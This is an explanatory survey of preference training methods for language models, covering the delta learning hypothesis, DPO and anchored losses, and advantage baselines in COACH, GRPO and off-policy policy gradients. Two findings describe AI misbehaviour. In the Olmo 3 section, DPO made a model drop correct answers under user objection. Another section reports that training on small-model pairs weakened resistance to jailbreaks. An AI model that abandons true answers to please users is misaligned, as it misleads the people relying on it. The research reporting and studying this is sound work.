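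Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this happens often enough to train models on. They call the quality gap between the two responses the delta. They hypothesize that preference training on some natural pairs takes the learner beyond the quality of the chosen response, even though that response is no better than what the learner can already write and fine-tuning on it therefore hurts or at best doesn't help. If they are right, a response that is undesirable as a target for a strong model can still be useful training data for it.

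The first experiment used a version of UltraFeedback without responses from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, so stronger models' responses could not explain any improvement. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

| Learner | Before | Fine-tuned on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

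Imitation greatly reduced performance. For example, the larger model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 24.9 to 8.9. DPO on the same responses improved both models, though the larger one gained only 0.6 points.

In a second experiment, the learner never trained on a chosen response better than its own. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. Fine-tuning the larger model on its own answers lowered its average across eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 62.7. Training it with DPO to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's raised the average to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small, but the two DPO runs used the same texts and method, so apart from noise, the difference between them must come from which response was labeled as preferred.

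### A direction without a stopping point

Geng and colleagues also tested the idea on a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 before training.

| Training | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
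| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning on responses with three sections reduced the number of sections the learner wrote towards three. Training it to prefer three sections to two increased the number, although both responses had fewer sections than it usually wrote. The learner had learned the direction of the difference, towards more sections, and wrote far more of them than any response in the data.

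After training, the model followed the pairs' direction much too far and turned nearly every word into a heading. A preference pair gives a direction but no stopping point, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses and falls as that gap widens. Suppose the model generalizes from the pairs so that each extra section triples a response's probability relative to a response without it. A response with three sections then gains threefold on one with two, which lowers the loss, but a response with ten gains about 2,000-fold on the one with three. Since probabilities sum to one, both responses in the pair become less likely.

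Nobody would want 81 headings, but the same thing could happen with a quality that people do want in moderation. When Geng and colleagues read through pairs from two small Qwen models, they found that the better response often gave more detail, or reasoned step by step where the other just gave an answer. More detail is an improvement only up to a point, and the pairs don't contain that point. The trainer has to find it by limiting the learner's drift from the reference model and by checking its outputs during training. (Imitation is no precision tool either. Fine-tuning on responses with nine sections took the model to almost 25.)

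### Matching data from much stronger models

The larger test was against Tülu 3, a leading open recipe for training a model after its initial pretraining. To build its preference data, 22 models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, responded to about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o judged the responses. The judging alone cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the pool with two small models from the same family. The larger one always wrote the chosen response and the smaller one the rejected response, so no judge was needed. With a 3-billion-parameter model writing the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6 percent of the original computation.

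The next table shows averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Chosen model's own average | Learner's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs did as well as the original data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 on average and the original ones at 4.44. The result also held for OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen 3B pairs and to 54.8 with the preference data its developers had built. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs for Tülu, its labels matched the ranking by model size 80.5 percent of the time, and training on them gave a score of 62.9.

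Not all of this is learning from worse responses, though. Qwen 3B's average is slightly higher than the learner's, and it beats the learner on seven of the eleven benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 and the learner scores 31.2, so the learner's rise to 42.6 on that test could come from moving towards better solutions. Even Qwen 1.5B, which is far weaker overall, scores 41.6 on MATH, so a model's average score is a poor guide to whether its response to a particular prompt is better than the learner's.

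The results on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, are cleaner evidence. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 there, and the learner scores 76.0. Geng and Lambert (2026) report in *Research in the Wild*, a July talk, that imitating the 3B model's answers lowered the learner's score to 70.3, and imitating the 1B model's lowered it to 46.4. Training the learner to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's raised its score to 81.5. Qwen 1.5B scores only 66.2, but its pairs still raised the learner's score to 79.8.

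The recipe also passed on weaknesses. Training on the Qwen 3B pairs cut Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7 percent, while training on the original data cut it to 79.1 percent. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1 percent resistance), so the pairs favored responses from the less resistant model. Geng and colleagues think this explains the larger drop.

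### Twenty-one model pairings

To separate the quality gap from the quality of the chosen response, Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gap for a pairing is the difference between the two models' average scores. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset.

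Performance rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Both this data and the Qwen 3B pairs had gaps above 0.55, which could explain why they gave such similar results.

The chosen response's own quality mattered as well, in a more limited way. The pairing with Qwen 1.5B as the chosen model improved the learner by less than its gap would predict, and it was the only pairing whose chosen model was much weaker than the learner. Once the chosen model was about as good as the learner, making it stronger added little. Fine-tuning on single responses behaved quite differently. It helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the learner, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Even so, fine-tuning on the 72B model's responses gained less than DPO with 3B responses as the chosen ones. (Tülu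 had already been through fine-tuning on strong responses, so a second round may have had less to offer.)

So pairs of responses well below the learner's own level still improve it, though by less than stronger pairs would, whereas imitating responses that weak makes it worse.

Two of the 21 datasets made the learner worse. One paired responses from the 72B model with responses from the 32B model, and the other paired the 72B model's with the 14B model's. In both, every response came from a model much stronger than the learner. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training, an effect called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues conjecture that this effect is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the learner's own, because training then pushes the learner away from good behaviour.

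That explanation can't be complete. Six of the 21 pairings used only models with at least 7 billion parameters, all probably stronger than the learner, yet only four of those six left it at or above its starting score. A small quality gap between the paired responses may have contributed, since the learner gains little from a weak contrast while it moves away from both responses. Geng and colleagues leave open which properties of the difference between responses matter besides its size.

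### Two weak teachers in logistic regression

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning works in a much simpler setting, logistic regression with two possible answers. Each input is a list of d random numbers. A classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and answers 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative. Its weights can be pictured as an arrow in a space of d dimensions, and one arrow gives the correct answer every time. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one:

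accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

An 80 percent accurate learner is therefore 36 degrees off, a 70 percent accurate teacher is 54 degrees off, and a 60 percent accurate teacher is 72 degrees off. Both teachers label every input. Training teaches the learner to prefer the better teacher's answer to the worse teacher's, even when the worse teacher is right.

When the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel and the learner doesn't change. When they disagree, it moves towards the better teacher's answer. Averaged over all inputs, the update points along the difference vector

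v = u_c − u_r

where u_c and u_r are the two teachers' arrows, scaled to length one. Each teacher is wrong about many things. But the better teacher's arrow has a larger component in the correct direction, so some of that direction survives the subtraction.

The rest of v consists of the teachers' errors, and these could do harm. Write α_0, α_c and α_r for the cosines of the angles between the correct arrow and those of the learner, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Let e_0 be the part of the learner's arrow (also scaled to length one) that lies at right angles to the correct one, and e_v the same part of v. The first steps of training improve the learner if

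κ = (α_c − α_r) · (1 − α_0²) − α_0 · (e_0 · e_v) > 0

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the learner approaches perfection. The second term measures how closely the teachers' errors align with errors the learner already makes. Neither term requires the teachers to be better than the learner.

In the example, the useful signal is 0.279 × 0.345, or about 0.096. In the worst case, where one teacher shares the learner's errors exactly and the other has the opposite errors, the second term reaches about 0.84 and far exceeds the signal. This is very unlikely in a space with many dimensions, where two arrows drawn at random are almost always close to perpendicular, which makes the second term close to zero. By a rough calculation, random teachers of this accuracy satisfy the condition about 70 percent of the time with 11 dimensions and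 95 percent of the time with 101. Geng and colleagues' more cautious bound guarantees at least 90 percent with more than 2,000 dimensions.

The same example also shows that the guaranteed improvement can be small. If the errors are exactly perpendicular, the learner's accuracy peaks at about 80.2 percent, a gain of 0.2 points. With further training, its arrow turns towards v and its accuracy falls towards 57 percent, lower than either teacher's. This is the runaway headings problem again, in a setting where one can calculate it. The theorem therefore specifies a limited number of training steps.

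The theorem proves nothing about language models, and several of its assumptions are doubtful for them. It treats the teachers' errors as random, but language models used as teachers train on text that overlaps with the learner's and may share its misconceptions. It also uses a simplified loss without a reference model. It allows only two answers, so making one less likely always makes the other more likely. A language model can instead lower the probability of both responses in favour of a third, which anchored losses are designed to control. The theorem also can't explain the failures of the 72B pairings, since nothing in κ makes good teachers harmful.

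### Preference data for Olmo 3

In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, a family of open models trained partly with delta learning. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), fine-tuning on the outputs of Qwen3-32B hurt the model, but training it to prefer those outputs over ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B helped.

The next table gives scores for the versions of Olmo 3 that reason at length, before and after preference training.

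| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |

The 7B model improved on 11 of 17 benchmarks and the 32B model on 14. Both got worse at following precise instructions, but later reinforcement learning more than reversed the decline.

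Olmo 3 differs from Geng and colleagues' first experiments in that Qwen3-32B was stronger than the learner, beating the fine-tuned 7B Olmo on all 17 benchmarks. Low quality can therefore hardly explain why imitating its responses hurt Olmo. A likelier reason is that Olmo had already been fine-tuned on more than two million examples, many with reasoning written by two other strong models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. More demonstrations may have added little and could have disturbed what it had learned. Olmo still learned something new from the comparison between Qwen3-32B's responses and Qwen3-0.6B's. So a response can be a poor one for a particular learner to imitate even when it is better than the learner's own.

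The non-reasoning 7B model used a more varied mixture. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, report that it contained 125,000 pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, another 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 longer conversations. According to Geng and Lambert, the team deliberately included weak models in the judged pool and used the worst response as the rejected one, which widens the quality gap, and then added the pairs ranked by model size. Geng and Lambert note that SmolLM3 ended up with a similar setup.

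Their talk also lists problems that the original experiments didn't cover. The model sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. It did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which the slides appear to attribute to a bias towards length. Of two fine-tuned models, the one that was better before DPO could be much worse than the other afterwards. A trainer therefore can't tell from a learner's initial strength how much it will gain from a set of pairs.

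### Differences other than quality

If training follows the difference between two models, it follows every difference, whether or not anyone wanted it. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put this into a formula. Suppose the chosen model shows some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its responses, and the rejected model in a share p_r. Someone who looked only at that feature, and guessed when it didn't help, would identify the chosen response with a frequency of

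1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

With shares of 70 and 20 percent, that is 75 percent of pairs. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. In a varied pool of models, the one that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so the cue becomes less reliable.

The cues were strong. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B in 82 percent of pairs. Two Olmo 2 models wrote responses of similar length, but a simple classifier given only the formatting of their responses to mathematics problems still ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83 percent of the time. For another pair of models, the figure was 100 percent.

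Curci and colleagues also failed to reproduce the recipe's success. Six learners improved when trained on responses from many models that a judge had ranked. When trained on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, three of them got worse and the other three gained much less or nothing. A seventh, OLMo2-1B-SFT, gained 4.80 points on the judged data but lost an average of 0.14 across several single pairings of models. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average gain for three of four learners, but the gain remained well below that from judged data.

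This weakens the case for using one pair of models as a general recipe. It is weaker evidence on whether a learner can benefit from responses worse than its own, because many of the generators, such as Qwen3-32B, were probably much stronger than the learners, which had at most 8 billion parameters.

Blank and colleagues found a more troubling side effect in Olmo 3 by asking models factual questions and objecting to their correct answers. The non-reasoning 7B model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 32 percent of the time after DPO. When DPO used only the pairs that preferred Qwen3-32B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's, the rate was 35 percent. With the labels reversed, it was 0.6 percent.

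The pairs contained no clear examples of this behaviour. Only 4 percent of the conversations in the dataset had more than one turn, and the chosen responses endorsed the user's view slightly less often than the rejected ones. But Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the learner apparently picked up this tendency from many small differences in the text. Removing 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs made no difference. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

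Both APO-zero and APO-down had at least as large an effect as DPO. An anchor controls whether each response becomes more or less likely, but not which differences between the responses the learner generalizes.

Experiments on mathematical reasoning raise a further doubt about what pairs teach. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first confirmed the main pattern with Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model. Fine-tuning it on solutions from a weaker 7B model hurt it, but training it to prefer those solutions to a 3B model's helped about as much as DPO on checked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. They then took all the solutions from a single smaller model and varied which solutions in the pairs were correct. The learner started at about 71.1 percent and finished between 71.9 and 73.0 percent in every condition, including the one where it learned to prefer wrong solutions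 to right ones. Part of the gain must have come from something other than correct answers. Lee and colleagues think it was the quality of the reasoning steps, but it could also have been a general effect of training on mathematics.

### Delta learning and anchored losses

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warned against making a weak response more likely just because it is labeled as good. Geng and colleagues' fine-tuning results confirm that warning, since imitating weak responses makes them more likely and made strong learners worse. It is unclear why DPO, which also includes a push to make those responses more likely, did not make the learners worse.

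DPO may succeed on weak pairs because it soon stops pushing the learner towards the chosen response. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw both rewards rise briefly under DPO and then fall for a long time. For a learner that is better than both responses, the fall is roughly right, because it moves the learner away from both and furthest from the worse one. APO-down does this by design. The same behaviour would be harmful when both responses are better than the learner's, as Geng and colleagues suspect of the 72B pairings.

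This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, and neither paper tests it. Geng and colleagues describe both probabilities falling on the two harmful datasets, but it holds only if they also fell on the weak pairs. A fall also helps only if the probability moves to better responses. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' run on mostly weak pairs, DPO slightly lowered the average June score.

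*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by searching for information, using pairs from four families of weaker models. DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97 to 83 percent, even though they had filtered the chosen responses for correct format. When they switched to ORPO, which adds a fine-tuning term that raises the probability of the chosen response, the format recovered, and the best single set of pairs still improved the learner by about 3 points. A learner can therefore improve even when training makes weaker responses more likely, at least when those responses contain something worth preserving, such as a strict format.

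A direct test would use one fixed set of pairs and at least two learners, one that writes clearly better responses than both in each pair and one that writes clearly worse ones. Each learner would train with DPO, APO-zero, APO-down and plain fine-tuning, with several random seeds and separately tuned learning rates. Throughout training, the researchers would record the probabilities of both responses and regularly sample new ones to see what the learner produces instead. The pairs should come from a varied pool of models, so that the learner can't identify the preferred response by its style.

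If the inference is right, DPO should improve the stronger learner mainly after both probabilities begin to fall, and APO-down should do at least as well. APO-zero should lose much of that gain. For the weaker learner, APO-zero should do better than APO-down. A smaller first experiment would be to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the 72B-over-32B pairs again, using APO-zero. If keeping the chosen responses' probability from falling doesn't prevent the damage, the fall probably wasn't the cause.

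## Feedback and rewards measured against the learner's present performance

A person who watches the learner while giving feedback can take into account how good it already is, information that a preference pair doesn't include. For example, a trainer might praise the density answer about ice from a learner that usually gives the cold answer, but criticise it from one that usually gives the lattice answer.

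*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's current performance. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a goal on a grid as fast as possible without crossing any green cells. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

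The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, the bad dog walked straight through the green cells, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table gives the ratings for the first step of that round.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
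|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to reward the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior, and to punish it otherwise. The ratings for the bad dog differed significantly from the other two sets, which did not differ significantly from each other.

Improvement alone doesn't explain these results. If people had judged only improvement, the alright dog, which hadn't changed, should have received about zero, and the good dog, which had got worse, the lowest rating. Perhaps participants also compared the detour with the shortest route, or lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of feedback.

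MacGlashan and colleagues describe three useful training strategies that depend on the learner's current behaviour. With diminishing returns, the trainer praises a good action less as the learner adopts it. With differential feedback, the trainer responds more strongly to larger improvements or declines. With policy shaping, the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then punishes it once the learner can do better.

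All three follow from the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of the learner's actions

An action's value is the total reward the learner can expect after taking it. Its advantage is that value minus the learner's average, which weights each action's value by how often the learner takes it. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1 for a learner that always takes the worst action, but 2 − 3 = −1 for one that always takes the best. If the first learner starts taking the middle action half the time, its average rises to 1.5 and the advantage shrinks to 0.5. At 90 percent, the advantage is 0.1.

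### Feedback as a fixed reward or as an advantage

An earlier method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), treats feedback as a fixed property of the action. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, explain that TAMER learns to predict the feedback for each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. Each update depends on the difference between the feedback and the prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), instead treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. In simplified form, its update is

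change in the learner = step size · feedback · ∇log π(action)

TAMER and COACH handle faint praise differently. If TAMER predicts feedback of +10 for an action and the trainer gives +1, the prediction falls and the learner may abandon the action. COACH makes the action more likely after any positive feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they gave it many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, and taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once, and it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the estimate for staying below the estimate for moving.

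The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that required combining earlier lessons. One of the researchers did the training, and they reported no success rates, so this is more a demonstration than a controlled comparison.

If feedback depends on the learner's behaviour at the time, it can become outdated. Deep COACH, a later version that Poole and Lee describe, stores feedback and uses it again. It adjusts for how much more or less likely the learner has become to take the action since then. But that adjustment can't change the feedback's sign, so praise for a middling action remains praise after the learner has outgrown it. Clicks on a chatbot's approval button may have the same problem. A user accustomed to cold answers may approve of the density answer, and a trainer may later use that click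 to train a model that gives the lattice answer. (KTO's reference point doesn't correct for this, because it tracks how far the learner's probabilities have moved.)

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, studied three kinds of feedback a trainer might give: the immediate reward for an action, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the behaviour the trainer wants, and the action's advantage. They found that the original COACH can settle on poor behaviour under the first two because it ignores the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. In one of their examples, going left is better than going right only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if it were always 1.

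The corrected version, E-COACH, converges under all three kinds of feedback to a point where small changes bring no further improvement. The proofs assume that the trainer is consistent, and the varied ratings in the dog experiment make that assumption doubtful. They also show that advantage feedback gives the same expected update as feedback based on the action's full value, so subtracting the learner's average performance doesn't change what the learner is trained towards, as long as the feedback concerns actions the learner is taking now.

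### Baselines for language models

Reinforcement learning for language models usually replaces the human trainer with an automatic score. Training weights each response by its reward R minus the baseline b, the estimate of the learner's present performance:

expected update = average over the learner's responses of (R − b) · ∇log π(response)

Self-critical training, an early method for captioning images, uses the score of the learner's greedy output as its baseline. The learner produces this output by always picking the most probable next word. Training makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the average score of the others.

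Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard method for training models to reason, also samples a group. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, give its advantage as

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the density answer scores 0.6. In a group with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so the answer's advantage is +1.41. If the learner improves and its next group scores 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8, the mean rises to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays the same. The same answer, with the same score, now has an advantage of −1.41.

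With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, there is no such reversal. If the learner's success rate on a prompt is p, and the group is large enough to reflect it, the advantages are

correct answer: √( (1 − p) / p )

wrong answer: −√( p / (1 − p) )

| Success rate p | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 |

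A correct answer's advantage shrinks as the learner improves, but it never becomes negative, because no other response can score higher. When every response in the group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the learner stops training on that prompt.

### Why the sign change is harmless on fresh samples

It may look as if GRPO has changed its mind about the density answer. But if the learner wrote the responses itself, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update at all, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on which response was sampled. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the classical argument, which takes one line. The baseline contributes

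−b · Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = −b · Σ ∇π(y) = −b · ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible responses y. The first step holds because π(y) times the gradient of log π(y) equals the gradient of π(y). The second holds because the probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero.

Suppose a strong learner gives the cold answer 10 percent of the time, the density answer 20 percent and the lattice answer 70 percent. The answers score 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, so the learner's average score is 0.84. In the simplest kind of model, each answer has its own raw score, which training adjusts and the model converts into a probability. The table shows how much each sampled answer contributes, on average, to the change in the density answer's raw score.

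| Sampled answer | Baseline 0 | Baseline 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | −0.0040 | +0.0128 |
| Density | +0.0960 | −0.0384 |
| Lattice | −0.1400 | −0.0224 |
| Total | −0.0480 | −0.0480 |

Without a baseline, training pushes the density answer up whenever the learner samples it. But the learner samples the lattice answer more often, and the lattice answer earns a higher reward, so the density answer still becomes less likely overall. With a baseline of 0.84, training pushes the density answer down directly, and the total push is the same in both cases. For a weak learner with the probabilities of the cold and lattice answers swapped, the total is +0.0480 under any baseline.

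On-policy training measures each response against the learner's present performance even without a baseline, because the learner's other samples provide the comparison. Subtracting a good baseline makes the updates less noisy, so the learner needs fewer samples to find the right direction.

### Why the baseline matters for stored responses

The argument fails when the responses come from a fixed dataset. If μ(y) is the share of the data that consists of response y, the baseline contributes

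−b · Σ μ(y) ∇log π(y)

The gradients no longer cancel, because μ(y) has replaced the learner's own probability. The result is −b times the gradient that supervised fine-tuning would follow on the same data. Raising the baseline b therefore weakens the push to imitate every stored response, and lowering it strengthens that push.

Suppose the dataset contains only the density answer, which scores 0.6. With a baseline of zero, training makes the answer more likely for every learner. If the baseline is the learner's average score, the answer gets a weight of +0.24 for the weak learner, which averages 0.36, and −0.24 for the strong one, which averages 0.84. The answer is then desirable for the weak learner and undesirable for the strong one. Supervised fine-tuning never adjusts for the learner's performance. In Lv and colleagues' framework, it amounts to a policy-gradient method in which every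 response has an advantage of 1, however good the learner has become.

The baseline also changes where training ends. Suppose the dataset contains the cold and density answers in equal numbers. With no baseline, a learner that can fit any probabilities ends up giving the density answer 75 percent of the time, the cold answer 25 percent, and the lattice answer never, even if it almost always gave the lattice answer at first. With a baseline of 0.84, training lowers the probability of both stored answers. That suits the strong learner, but the decrease has no natural stopping point, and the data don't determine which responses become more likely instead. Anchored losses such as APO-down set the direction of change in a similar way, but lower the probabilities less strongly as the responses become less likely.

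One remedy is to multiply each response's update by an importance weight, which is the learner's probability of writing the response divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. With these weights, according to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), a baseline that doesn't depend on the response again leaves the expected update unchanged. This holds only if the other model could have written every response the learner might write. If the lattice answer can't appear in the data, reweighting the other answers can't make up for its absence.

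Importance weights also become unmanageable for long responses. If the learner gives each of 100 tokens a probability only 10 percent higher than the other model did, the weight is about 13,800. Trainers usually cap these weights, so the baseline matters again. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that with capped weights, a negative baseline discourages the learner from making responses much more likely than they were under the model that wrote them. A positive baseline has the opposite effect and makes the learner's output less varied.

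Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when training on another model's responses can at least leave an optimal learner unchanged. For a broad class of updates, they prove that the only ways to do this are to use importance weights for whole responses, or to penalise drift from a reference model and choose the right baseline.

The second way works because of how the penalty changes the optimum. Without a penalty, the best learner puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and stored responses with lower scores would still move it. With the penalty, the best learner satisfies

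R(y) − r(y) = the same constant for every response y

where r(y) is the log-ratio reward used in DPO. A response with a higher score has gained proportionally more probability, so the penalty exactly offsets its higher score. Subtracting the average of R − r over the stored responses then gives zero for each of them, and the learner stays put no matter which model wrote them.

For a learner that has not reached the optimum, this baseline doesn't determine whether a stored response's probability should rise or fall. Adding the same amount to every stored response's log-ratio reward raises the average by that amount too, so the update stays the same. DPO has the same limitation. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for this method therefore requires data that covers every response the learner might come to produce.

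They also show that shifting the baseline by a constant can make the learner pessimistic, meaning cautious about responses on which it has little data. Lowering the baseline adds imitation, which keeps the learner close to responses with known rewards. The learner is then guaranteed to do about as well as any policy the data covers well. A strong learner trained on weak responses could still end up worse than it started.

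### Complications in GRPO

GRPO doesn't exactly meet the conditions of the on-policy argument, because trainers often take several steps on the same batch, and the later steps use responses from a slightly older version of the learner. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes how such methods limit the probability ratios to keep training stable.

The group mean also includes the response under evaluation, so the baseline isn't independent of it. This is harmless because it only multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. In a group of eight, the expected update is one eighth smaller but has the same direction.

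Dividing by the group's standard deviation is more of a problem because it changes how much different prompts count and, when rewards are noisy, can change which response training favours. Suppose answer A always scores 0.3, while answer B scores 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. B has the higher average, 0.4. In groups of two, however, dividing by the standard deviation turns every unequal pair of scores into +1 and −1, so the size of the gap no longer matters. A scores higher than B in 60 percent of comparisons, so training moves the learner towards A, whereas it would move towards B without the division.

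*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studies models that learn to predict the probabilities of uncertain events. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group, which depends on the actual outcome as well as on the model's predictions. This gives different outcomes different weights, which made the models overconfident. Removing the division makes the expected advantage proportional to the true one.

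Rare successes can also receive too much weight. When one response in 16 is correct, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct response in a group that is half correct. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that some of these rare successes don't come from sound reasoning. A lucky guess on a hard problem would get almost four times the weight of a well-reasoned answer to a problem the learner solves half the time.

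Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, make nearly the opposite complaint, that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. They study groups that contain both right and wrong answers, because other groups produce no update, and they first consider GRPO's advantages without division by the standard deviation. With a success rate of 0.1 and eight responses per group, the average baseline in these mixed groups is 0.176. A correct answer gets an average advantage of about 0.79, when it should get 0.9.

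The difference is less serious than it sounds. The 0.79 is 0.9 reduced by one eighth, because the response is part of its own baseline. The excluded groups would have contributed nothing, so excluding them doesn't change the direction of the expected update for that prompt. Yang and colleagues note that the baseline is unbiased across all groups. Their remedy, which adjusts the weights by estimated difficulty, improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. That improvement may come from giving hard prompts more weight, which can help even when there is no bias to correct.

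Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, object to comparing each answer with its group's mean reward. Suppose a learner's four answers are all wrong, but a graded reward gives them −2, −2, −2 and −1. The mean is −1.75, so the last answer has an advantage of +0.75 before division by the group's standard deviation, and training makes that wrong answer more likely. In one batch from early in a GRPO run, 18 percent of the responses were wrong answers with positive advantages.

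CoRPO prevents this by keeping the baseline at or above the score of a minimally correct answer. With that floor at zero, all four answers have negative advantages. Once the group's average exceeds the floor, CoRPO works like GRPO.

Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge proposed solutions to coding or mathematics problems, then tested it on both. The table gives average accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
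|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it trained on and slightly better on the other, though one of these differences is only 0.2 points.

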